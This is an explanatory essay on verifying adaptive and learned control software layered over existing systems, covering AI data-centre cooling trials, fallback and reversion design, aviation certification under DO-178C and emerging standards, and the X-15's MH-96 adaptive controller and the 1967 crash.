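# Verifying intelligent software layered over existing control systems, and when a fallback to unassisted operation can be trusted

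## How an intelligent layer sits over an existing control system

Engineers often add adaptive or learned software to a machine that already works without it, such as an aircraft, a rocket, an insulin pump, a car or the cooling plant of a large building. The machine with its existing controls is the *base system*. The added software, which changes the commands that the base system acts on, is the *intelligent layer*. Such layers can save energy, money or human effort, but they are hard to verify. *Verification* means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets its stated requirements, which is difficult when the software keeps changing in use or when its effects depend on how dozens of other components behave. Designers therefore keep a *fallback*, which is the simpler controller, preset program or person that takes over when the intelligent layer is no longer operating. The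 switch to the fallback is called *reversion*.

### Cooling a data centre with and without the AI

A data centre is a building full of servers, and nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat. In a water-cooled plant, pumps carry the heat away in chilled water, large refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. All of this equipment can run without AI. Each chiller has a *setpoint*, a target temperature for the water leaving it, and a small controller that repeatedly measures the water temperature and adjusts the compressor to bring it closer to the setpoint. This is called *feedback control*. The parts that do the physical work, such as compressors, pumps, fans and valves, are *actuators*.

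A set of hand-written rules above these small loops determines which machines run and what setpoints they get. The trade calls these rules the Sequence of Operations, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports trials in two commercial facilities. The rules work, but they are coarse, because the cheapest combination of settings depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment, and nobody can write a good rule for every case.

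From 2016, Google's AI recommended settings that operators applied by hand, but the operators found this too laborious. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced a successor that acts directly. Every five minutes it feeds a snapshot from thousands of sensors to neural networks, which predict the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of commands would produce. The software drops combinations in which it has low confidence or that would break a safety limit, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, and sends it from the cloud to the building. In the later building trials, which used a similar algorithm, the layer chose setpoints and the number of machines running, while the small loops worked as before. This arrangement is common. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center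 cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned policy that also adjusts setpoints, such as the airflow that the supply fans must deliver.

A controller's *authority* is how far it may move the actuators, and a designer can limit it no matter how capable the controller is. At one of their sites, Luo and colleagues limited the software to chilled-water setpoints between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) and to running at most three chillers. Google at first confined its system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

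Google's system checks each proposed command twice before it reaches the plant. The AI's software first checks the command against operator-defined limits, and the building's local control system then checks it against its own limits. The local check adds protection because it does not depend on the neural networks being right about anything.

Checking a command is much easier than checking its consequences. Luo and colleagues could guarantee all 59 of their constraints on commands, such as a maximum setpoint, because comparing a number with a limit requires no forecast. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building, and the team could only predict whether those would be met. They trained ten networks instead of one and kept a wider margin where the networks' predictions differed.

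Predictions still fail, so a component called the *monitor* has to watch the plant itself and decide when control must pass to the fallback. In the building trials, this happened automatically when the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or when it produced no command because of a bug or contradictory constraints. The tolerance was necessary because the old rules broke the constraints about as often as the AI did, and some of the limits turned out to be too tight for either to meet.

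When the AI is off, the hand-written rules set the targets again. Google's operators can switch back to the rules at any time, and the system smooths the transfer to avoid sudden changes in the plant. In the building trials, the rules were the default. The AI could control the plant only after an operator flipped a switch, and after a manual shutdown only an operator could restore its control.

Those trials also used the fallback unusually often. To compare the two controllers fairly, Luo and colleagues alternated them daily over three months, so each plant went back to its old rules dozens of times as a matter of routine. They discarded the first two hours of data after every handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. Even when the reversion is smooth, the old rules have to start from whatever state the layer left the plant in.

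### Where learned cooling control stands in 2026

The savings reported for these systems depend heavily on the baseline. DeepMind (2016) reported up to 40% less cooling energy, and Gamble and Gao reported savings of around 30% against the plants' own past performance. Luo and colleagues found savings of 9% and 13%, but these smaller figures are better evidence because they compared the system with rules that engineers had just retuned, in the same season, and corrected for weather and load. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, describes the 2016 figure as still the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports measured savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control on a real data-centre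 cooling system.

Public evidence from working plants is thin. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that this evidence has not kept pace with the algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts only the two building trials. It does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning (software that learns from the results of its own actions) without a better public source. That seems too strict, given that Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google, call their own core algorithm similar to Google's. But Google's public reporting does lack detail. Its *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that the company's data centres drew only 9% more energy in 2025 than their computers used, without showing how much learned control contributes.

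Most operators are still unwilling to let AI control setpoints. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 71% of operators said they would let a properly trained AI analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 31% would let it set things like cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, lists the usual objections, including loss of control and decisions that nobody can inspect, and expects operators to prefer software that only advises. Google started with roughly this kind of advisory software in 2016.

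Some companies are moving the other way. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 announcement, now runs Phaidra, which sells learned cooling control. Phaidra (2026) reported live tests on liquid-cooled AI clusters, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave, and said the two firms were extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

### A controller, a program or a person

Google's on-site rules are the most reassuring kind of fallback, a simpler controller. They still read sensors and correct errors, so they handle a hot afternoon much as they did before the AI was installed. However, they depend on those sensors being accurate.

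A preset program sends commands fixed in advance, whatever the plant is doing. Vigilent, an American firm that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, uses a fallback that comes close to this. If the AI controls have a problem, its fail-safes ensure full cooling, whatever the temperature. According to Smolaks, the firm maintains that its product has never caused an outage. Full cooling works as a fallback because it is tolerable in nearly all conditions. Too much cooling wastes electricity but does the servers little harm. An insulin pump that returns to a preset dose has less room for error because the patient's needs keep changing.

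A person can notice things that no rule covers. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an expert can review the simulated outcome of a command before it reaches the plant, then approve it, change it or substitute a conservative strategy. But people need time, readable instruments and practice, and a good intelligent layer takes away the practice. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises this concern about data-centre staff. An operator who has not run the plant by hand for two years may be a weaker fallback than the designers assumed, even though the design has not changed.

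### Failing safe and failing operational

A system is *fail-safe* if a failure leads to a state that does no harm. Railway brakes that clamp on when air pressure drops are the classic example, because they stop the train and a stopped train is usually safe. A system is *fail-operational* if it keeps performing its function after a failure. This is necessary when stopping would itself be dangerous, as with flight controls, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air for repairs.

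In a cooling system, the AI can fail safe, because the existing rules carry on when it stops sending commands. The cooling itself must keep running, because the servers go on producing heat. Large chiller plants therefore often have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly as spares. Operators also install spare power equipment. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% of operators most commonly install twice the power equipment they need, and another 40% install one unit more than they need.

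The AI is safe to switch off only because the existing control system underneath it keeps working. Where that system cannot do the job alone, operators cannot rely on turning the AI off as a safeguard.

*Graceful degradation* means losing performance in steps instead of losing the whole function at once. In a cooling plant, the local system could reject one bad command and leave the AI running. After a serious violation, it would switch back to the hand-written rules. If those could not hold the temperature, every chiller would run at full power, and if the coolant were still too warm, the processors would slow themselves down. The computing would continue throughout, more expensively and then more slowly, while people looked for the fault. The drawback is that there are more modes to verify and more switches between modes that can go wrong.

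### Why cooling is an easy case

The existing control system can run the plant without the AI, because nobody removed the old controls when adding it or designed the plant to depend on the AI. In the building trials, the AI issued a new command every five minutes, so a monitor that took a minute to detect trouble would usually have been fast enough. If the AI cuts a plant's energy use by 13%, going back to the existing rules raises it by about 15% (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15). Operators don't welcome the higher bill, but it doesn't make them hesitate to revert.

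These advantages can erode. Phaidra describes clusters of AI processors whose power draw jumps from idle to maximum within seconds, while ordinary feedback control takes three to five minutes to respond because it waits for the coolant to warm. Operators have traditionally compensated for that delay by over-cooling. Phaidra's controller reads the power draw directly, and the company reports a response in under ten seconds and temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller. It then proposes using this improvement to run the coolant warmer. If an operator does so, the fallback becomes weaker even though the old controller is unchanged, because that controller would take over a hotter plant with less margin and respond as slowly as before.

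This raises two questions that apply well beyond cooling. The first is what engineers can show about the intelligent layer before they rely on it. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, so the software in use differed slightly from the version they had examined the day before. Some of their early models predicted energy use well without taking the commands into account, because the old rules had hardly varied those commands in the training data. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned control of liquid cooling, recommends a period of "shadow mode", in which the software computes commands from live data and operators compare them with what the existing controller does. This is sensible and risk-free, but it doesn't show how the plant would respond to the commands, because they never reach it. Zhang and colleagues try commands on a simulation updated with live readings, which helps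 to the extent that the simulation is accurate. Any kind of testing covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try.

The other question is what the fallback needs in order to work when it is called on. Data centres have long used backup equipment to keep the power on when something else fails, but this equipment can fail too. Donnellan and colleagues report that, among IT outages caused by power problems, 39% involved the battery systems that bridge a power cut, 34% the switches that transfer the load to another source, and 28% the generators. A fallback for an intelligent layer has to be intact and regularly exercised, and it has to start soon enough to recover the system from whatever state the layer has left it in. It also has to work despite whatever went wrong with the layer. For instance, a faulty temperature sensor could lead the AI to request too little cooling, and then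 give the same wrong reading to the rules that replace it.

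## Why aircraft software rules do not fit a controller that adapts

Luo and colleagues could try their cooling software on a working plant because the plant could go back to its old rules and most mistakes would only waste energy. Aviation authorities want the evidence before an aircraft carries passengers. *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, examined whether the agency's software rules could cover a controller that keeps learning in flight. NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed the technology. Engineers at the aerospace company Honeywell then went through the main software standard objective by objective, using one adaptive flight controller as an example.

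An *adaptive system* uses feedback about itself or its surroundings to change its behaviour during use. Industrial plants and guided missiles already used such systems in 2016, but civil aircraft did not. Adaptive systems appeal to aircraft designers because a controller that retunes itself might keep a damaged aircraft flyable when a fixed controller could not.

### What certification assumes

To certify a system before it enters operation, engineers must be able to specify what its software should do, work out the correct output for a given input, and compare that with what the software produces. An adaptive controller makes each of these steps harder.

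Developers of airborne software usually supply this evidence by following DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept it. The standard grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor) and level E (none). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

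Engineers turn the aircraft's system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then into source code. At every step they check that they haven't lost or added anything. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. A line that no test reaches is a warning that either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

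### Going through the objectives

An adaptive controller contains a model of how its designers want the aircraft to respond and a learning part that compares this model with the aircraft's actual response. The learning part adjusts parameters such as the *gain*, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. These parameters are real numbers, so they have infinitely many possible settings even within a narrow range.

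The table condenses what Wilkinson and colleagues recorded for their example.

| Task under DO-178B/C | Harder for the adaptive controller? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving software requirements from system requirements | Yes | Behaviour depends on operating history, and stability can get lost as engineers split a requirement into parts |
| Tracing requirements to code and back | Yes | The trace has to cover everything the controller might learn and rule out anything unintended |
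| Establishing worst-case memory use and running time | Yes | The worst case may depend on the learned state |
| Writing tests with their expected results | Yes | The right answer depends on the learned state and on whether the controller is still adjusting |
| Showing by test that the finished program is correct | Yes | Tests are probably inadequate for all possible behaviour |
| Measuring how much of the code the tests exercised | Yes | Tests can exercise all the code and still leave most learned states untried |
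| Building the program, following coding standards, separating software partitions, explaining test results | Probably not | Learning makes little difference here |

No objective failed outright, but the team recorded which ones were difficult to meet for one particular controller. It ran out of resources before settling every entry. It also found the general question of whether the standard suits adaptive systems as a class extremely difficult.

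The example controller's learned values depend on the flights it has made, so a tester on the ground doesn't know which values to start from. Randomness was not the problem, because the controller was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and learned values would always produce the same output.

### Behaviour that changes after approval

Suppose a controller contains the instruction "command = gain × error". Once a test executes that line, the coverage measurement counts it as exercised. If the controller later learns a gain of 200 instead of 2, the aircraft behaves very differently even though the line is the same. The test evidence is still accurate, but only for the controller with the old gain.

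Engineers normally test a large range of inputs by dividing it into groups that the software treats alike and testing a few members of each group. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted an equivalent method for learned states and a measure of how much of the learned range the verification had covered, but they reported that neither was known. Without them, an engineer can run thousands of tests and have no principled way to tell how much of that range remains untested.

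Adapting has hazards of its own. An aircraft may be less stable while its controller is still adjusting to a new condition. During a long, quiet cruise, the controls hardly move and the sensor readings are mostly noise. A controller that keeps adapting to that noise can drift away from good settings, and the crew may not notice until they next need a sharp manoeuvre.

### Learned parts that nobody can trace to a requirement

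Stopping the learning before the first flight would solve the problem of change, but an engineer would still have to explain what the software had learned. A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights set by a training program. A reviewer can look for the lines of conventional code that enforce a maximum bank angle, but in a network the same limit may exist only as a tendency spread across many weights.

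Coverage measurements also can't reveal unintended functions in a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

Traceability and adaptation are separate problems. A controller that adjusts one gain by a short handwritten rule can be fully traceable even though it changes in flight. Nobody can link the individual weights of an image-recognition network to requirements, even when those weights are frozen.

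EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, in which the developer documents the data and training in enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct how each version was produced. The developer must also measure performance on independent data and quantify how well the model should generalise to new inputs. This evidence is useful and can reveal a biased or mislabelled dataset, but it is statistical and provides little information about how the model will handle a rare input unlike anything in the data.

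### Failure analysis when the system can repair itself

Safety engineers have two standard ways of connecting component failures to accidents. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, they ask of each component what would happen if it failed. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods assume that the links between cause and effect do not change.

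Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006), in *Safety and Dependability Analysis of Self-Adaptive Systems*, show how this assumption fails in a small factory cell. Three robots drill a hole in each workpiece, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot carries all three tools but normally does only one job. A broken drill would stop production in a conventional cell, but in this one the robots swap jobs and work resumes. A fault tree that linked "drill breaks" to "production stops" would be correct only until the robots swapped jobs.

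They therefore changed the definition of a *critical* set of failures. In the original method, a set is critical if the hazard can occur with no failure outside the set. This is written E(λ until H), where H is the hazard, λ means that no failure outside the set has occurred, and E means "in at least one possible run of the system". For adaptive systems the condition becomes E(λ until EG(H ∧ λ)), where G means "from then on", so a set is critical only if the hazard can become permanent. In the factory cell, with one job per robot, at least three tools now have to break for a set to be critical, for example all three drills.

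The definition suits a factory, where a pause costs money, but it is too lenient for an aircraft, which may not survive ten seconds without control even if the controller would have recovered a second later. An aviation version would need to limit how long the hazard can last. According to the paper, its modelling language can be extended to express such limits, but someone would still have to determine the worst-case recovery time.

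Self-repair also uses up reserves. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-\* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) observes that each component failure leaves less redundancy for later reconfigurations. A controller that smoothly compensates for a weakening actuator may therefore hide the weakness from the crew until it can no longer compensate.

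### Interactions among components

A system can fail even when every component works as its designers intended, because certain conditions in several components coincide. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components. If a function depends on ten components, each with four modes such as normal, degraded, restarting and off, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take about two years without a break.

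Engineers can avoid most of this effort by testing every pair of modes. Ten components form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of modes, for 720 combinations in all. Each test sets all ten components, so it covers 45 combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720. This works very well if faults come from one or two components.

A test suite that tries every pair of component modes can still miss a fault that requires three components to be in particular modes. Ten components with four modes each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations of modes, for a total of 7,680 three-way combinations. A single test covers 120 of them, so thirty tests can cover at most 3,600 and must leave more than half untried, even if they cover every pair. The loss of an X-15 research aircraft in 1967 involved a three-way interaction of this kind.

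Assuming four modes per component also understates the complexity of adaptive software. A gain that can take any value in a range has no natural list of modes, so engineers may have no modes to count until they find a way to group the learned states.

Nafz and colleagues propose a way to avoid enumerating the million combinations. For each component, engineers write down what it guarantees to the others and what it relies on them to provide. If everything each component relies on follows from the other components' guarantees, the engineers can prove properties of the whole system from ten separate proofs. The method also defines a "corridor" of correct states. The adaptive algorithm can propose any new configuration, but a checker examines each proposal during operation and accepts only those that lead back to the corridor. The proof therefore holds regardless of how the algorithm works.

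This is probably the most attractive idea in the older literature on adaptive systems, but it works only if people have written down every way the components affect one another. Two computers may exchange perfectly specified messages and still affect each other through a shared power supply, a shared cooling fan or a tired pilot. The proof omits such interactions unless somebody thought to include them.

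### How much testing would be enough

Engineers could instead fly the system long enough for any serious fault to appear. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can conclude only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/T per hour.

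A million failure-free hours therefore support a failure rate of about three per million hours. For systems whose failure would be catastrophic on a large airliner, regulators look for a rate closer to one per billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

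Nobody can do this for conventional software either, so DO-178C sets no numerical failure rate for software and relies on disciplined development and review. An adaptive controller makes the statistical problem harder because the failure-free hours must come from the same system under the same kind of conditions. With daily retraining, as in the cooling trials, each version runs for only 24 hours. On their own, 24 failure-free hours can only support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/24 per hour, or one failure every eight hours.

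Much of the evidence from hours accumulated on earlier versions still applies if an engineer can show that the new controller behaves like the old one wherever it matters. The engineer has to show this by analysis, because the hours alone can't establish it.

### Proofs, safety arguments and limits on authority

Wilkinson and colleagues make roughly this reply. They think the difficulty of testing an adaptive system cannot be overcome unless analysis guides the tests, and they want proofs and simulation to provide more of the evidence. DO-178C helps because its supplements let developers earn credit through mathematical analysis where DO-178B would have expected testing.

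A proof can establish which gains keep a controller stable. Suppose a simple controller pushes a deviation *x* back towards zero at a rate of *k* times the deviation, so that dx/dt = −kx. If it acts continuously, the deviation shrinks for every positive gain *k*. But flight software acts in steps. If it updates every *h* seconds, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − kh, and the deviation shrinks only when kh is between 0 and 2. At 50 updates a second, *h* is 0.02 and the gain has to stay below 100. At a gain of 110, the multiplier is −1.2, so the deviation changes sign and grows by a fifth at every step.

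If the designer keeps the gain between 10 and 90, the proof covers every value the controller could learn. No test programme could try them all, because there are infinitely many. The proof fails without this limit, and the designer needs the proof to know where to set it.

The example also shows how a correct proof can mislead. The proof treated time as continuous, so it appeared to permit any gain. For reasons like this, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend discrete-time models for digital controllers. They also recommend that designers list the assumptions behind every proof and have a monitor check for violations during flight. A real aircraft's gain limit would be lower than the one calculated here, because its actuators lag and its structure bends.

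Their recommendations start at the level of the whole aircraft system, before anyone writes software. Engineers would first build a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. They would then design the system so that the claims hold, and only after that apply DO-178C to the code. For the example controller, the safety objectives come down to these:

- The learning has to be stable and settle on an answer, both in the analysis made during development and in flight, where a monitor checks it.
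- The adaptive controller may take control only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off must not jolt the aircraft, so the software fades gradually from one controller to the other.
- It must not learn from noise, so it ignores small signals and adapts only when the aircraft's response carries real information.

Each learned parameter also has to stay within a known range that engineers can verify. The design has to specify what happens if one leaves that range, so the fallback becomes part of the case for approval. In this approach, called *runtime assurance*, a monitor checks an unverified controller during operation, and a trusted fallback takes over if necessary. The standards body ASTM covers its use in aircraft in standard F3269.

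This is a good plan with two acknowledged weaknesses. Some of the analysis tools did not exist in 2016, including adequate ones for proving that the final machine code meets its requirements and finishes on time. There was also no known rule for deciding when a list of requirements is complete, so an engineer could prove that a controller satisfies every listed safety property and still lose the aircraft because of one that nobody wrote down.

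Giving an adaptive controller less authority makes it easier to show that the rest of the aircraft can cope with anything the controller does, but also makes it less able to help when a wing is damaged. Wilkinson and colleagues thought their method would fit within the existing regulatory framework without major change. A decade later, regulators have chosen a more restrictive approach.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

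Regulators and standards bodies have mostly dealt with adaptation by excluding it. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, began work on learned software in 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains why the committee concluded that existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI in aircraft. The committee responded with a new standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

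The draft of the first issue, as presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), applies only to models that developers train offline on examples with known answers and then leave unchanged. It also stops at level C, so it excludes software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee had about 1,800 comments to work through after its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the standard is still a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

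Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components trained offline, and only below levels A and B. It will not relax the requirements for a learned component just because the component is part of a larger system. The FAA, the other main regulator, is likewise starting with "learned" software, which no longer changes, rather than "learning" software, which does. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. This is a level D function, and pilots can ignore the suggestions.

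The FAA also worries that the committee drafting the standard has concentrated on how developers build a model and given too little attention to how the finished model performs. The criticism seems fair, since a well-documented training process can still produce a bad model. But measuring the finished model's performance would again require an impractical amount of testing, at least for failures as rare as those that matter at level A.

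European rules are further along, though still in draft. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself admit controllers that learn in flight, because developers can train a controller this way in a simulator and freeze it before flight.

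Freezing the software is a sensible first step because it prevents behaviour from changing after approval and lets operating hours accumulate on one version. It does not make a neural network traceable or reduce the number of ways components can interact. It also gives up the main attraction of adaptive control, because a frozen controller can cope with a damaged wing only if its designers planned for similar damage or its training included it.

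Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows developers to do this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning. The article does not specify how quickly a backup must act, what condition the system may be in when the backup takes over, or whether the backup may share sensors with the software it replaces.

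## The X-15's adaptive flight control and the 1967 accident

Pilots flew the X-15 with a controller that retuned itself in flight almost sixty years before aviation's standards committees set out to exclude such software from airliners. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used between 1959 and 1968 to study flight at more than five times the speed of sound and at the edge of space. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (14 km). After the rocket burned out, the pilot coasted over the top of a long arc, re-entered the atmosphere and glided to a landing. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes.

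After an explosion during a ground engine test wrecked the third of the three X-15s, the manufacturer rebuilt it with the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell control system meant for the Dyna-Soar, a spaceplane that never flew (NASA, 2015). The base system underneath had a mechanical linkage from the pilot's stick to hydraulic actuators on the tail, plus small rockets for turning the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work. The MH-96 added its own control movements to the pilot's.

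### A gain kept at the edge of oscillation

With the MH-96 engaged, the pilot moved the stick to set a desired rate of rotation. The controller compared this with the measured rate and multiplied the difference by its gain to set the tail's movement. In thin air a degree of tail movement barely turns the aircraft, so the gain has to be high, but in dense air the same gain makes the aircraft overreact. On these flights the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from nearly zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot (90 kPa).

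A simple model shows how a controller can find the right gain without measuring the air. In it, the error *x* shrinks at a rate set by the gain *K* and the tail's effectiveness *E*, but every correction arrives *τ* seconds late, so dx/dt = −KE·x(t − τ). The error dies away only while KEτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At that value the loop oscillates indefinitely because each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and an effectiveness of 5, this critical gain is about 3. If thinner air reduces the effectiveness to 0.5, the critical gain rises to about 31. A controller that keeps its gain just below the critical value therefore compensates for changes in air density.

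Above the critical gain, the oscillation in this equation grows indefinitely. In a real aircraft, it grows until it reaches a physical limit, often the maximum speed of an actuator, and then continues at a constant size. This self-sustaining oscillation is called a *limit cycle*.

The MH-96 set its gain by monitoring a very small limit cycle, a sustained oscillation in the control loop. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the gain rose automatically until the loop was on the verge of instability. A filter isolated movement near the expected frequency of oscillation, and motors lowered the gain if that movement was above a preset level and raised it if it was below. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that the system also often drove the actuators to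 their maximum speed and produced limit cycles in flight.

*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a 1970 account by Thompson and Welsh from NASA's Flight Research Center, describes how this method of measurement could make the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise or busy piloting could contain components at the filter's frequency, which lowered the gain even though nothing was unstable. A large, slow command could push the electronics to their limits and hide the small oscillation, so that the gain rose past the critical value. Both errors occurred on the aircraft's last flight.

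### The record over 65 flights

The MH-96 flew 65 times and went as high as 354,200 feet (108 km). According to NASA, it kept the aircraft's response to the stick almost constant in nearly all conditions where the tail was effective, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to achieve this. During re-entry, it damped the aircraft's swinging earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s did. Modes that held a chosen attitude or angle gave the pilot time to check instruments. In a simulator, engineers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

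In denser air the benefit was small. Pilots rated the fixed-gain aircraft about as highly, and Thompson and Welsh doubted that an adaptive controller was worth its complexity. They also reported that the aircraft felt completely solid until the pilot lost control, because the controller cancelled the changes in attitude and stick force that normally warn of falling speed. They attributed this to a design in which the pilot commands a rate of rotation, which a fixed-gain system could also offer, rather than to adaptation.

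Earlier flights had shown signs of trouble. Lorenzo and colleagues recount that on the fourth flight with the MH-96, in 1962, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while a hold mode opposed him, and the aircraft strayed far from its planned course. On two other flights, the X-15 became briefly uncontrollable in roll. Its tail surfaces moved together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll, so when pitch used up all the available movement, none was left for roll. NASA traced these incidents partly to a pitch gain that was at its maximum, far above critical.

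The hardware was reliable, with only two lasting failures that affected performance in 65 flights, and the pilot noticed just one of them. But the 64 flights before the accident totaled only about 13 hours in the air. Even if all of them had been faultless, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one every four hours.

### Backups inside the controller

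The MH-96 had two complete electronic channels for each axis, and either could work alone. If one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. The two gain computers were interlocked so that a fault in one could not drive the gain above the critical value. Monitor circuits disconnected both adaptive channels for failures that this arrangement could not handle.

That would have left the pilot without damping, so the designers added fixed-gain channels in parallel. These ran all the time, so the changeover didn't depend on a switch and caused no jolt. The designers also set a minimum for the adaptive gain, which NASA judged high enough for satisfactory emergency handling throughout the flight envelope. This design is a very good fallback for a component that stops working.

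The fixed-gain channels could only add to the gain, so they could not correct one that was too high. The monitors checked for broken components, but an intact controller could still oscillate. The last resort was the mechanical linkage, but NASA considered a successful re-entry from high altitude unlikely without damping. The aircraft could fly without the MH-96 in some conditions but probably not in others, which makes it a much harder case than a cooling plant.

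### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams piloted the aircraft's 65th flight. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists eight purposes for the flight, including measuring the solar spectrum and collecting micrometeorites. Another involved a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod, which had not operated on a high-altitude flight before. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that managers had not required environmental testing, which checks that equipment works in conditions such as very thin air, because they did not class the probe as critical to flight. The times below are from the same paper.

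The bomber released the X-15 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet (27 km), the probe's motor began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The electrical noise lowered the MH-96's gains. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, but the MH-96 also armed the small rockets when its gain reached 90% of maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. As a result, moving the usual stick did not fire the rockets for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere.

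Nothing in the cockpit indicated this. Thompson and Welsh point out that the rockets had happened to rearm each time Adams was due to perform a particular manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he was watching for it.

Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. At 10:31:34 he switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. While he rocked the wings for an experiment, he exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Noise then disabled the pitch and roll dampers, and he restored them within about five seconds. Ground controllers had seen erratic data from the aircraft since the arcing began, but they kept telling him he was on course.

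At 10:33:05, shortly after the peak of 266,000 feet (81 km), Adams changed to the left-hand stick, which controlled the rockets directly. He apparently read the attitude indicator as if it were in normal mode rather than precision mode, and turned the nose further off course. At about 240,000 feet (73 km) the X-15 was flying sideways. It went into a spin at close to five times the speed of sound, and Adams reported the spin by radio at 10:34:01.

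Adams's large commands and the fast rotation hid the small oscillation that normally held the gains down, so all the gains rose to maximum. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope disconnected the yaw damper, because it treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a fault. The gyroscope was working, and Adams received no indication that the damper had been disconnected.

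The spin stopped after three turns, at about 120,000 feet (37 km), and left the aircraft diving upside down at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at 26 degrees per second, their maximum speed. Each sweep covered 20 degrees, so a full cycle took about a second and a half. Adams could no longer control pitch or roll effectively, because both depended on these surfaces. After 17 seconds of this, at about 60,000 feet (18 km), the X-15 broke up, killing Adams.

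### Explaining the final oscillation

Thompson and Welsh used the flight's recorded data to establish what the gains and the tail did and in what order. They neither blamed adaptation alone nor cleared it. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air grew denser, but commands from either the pilot or the controller prevented this, and the tail began to oscillate. They listed several changes that would have avoided the problem, including faster actuators and separate control surfaces for pitch and roll.

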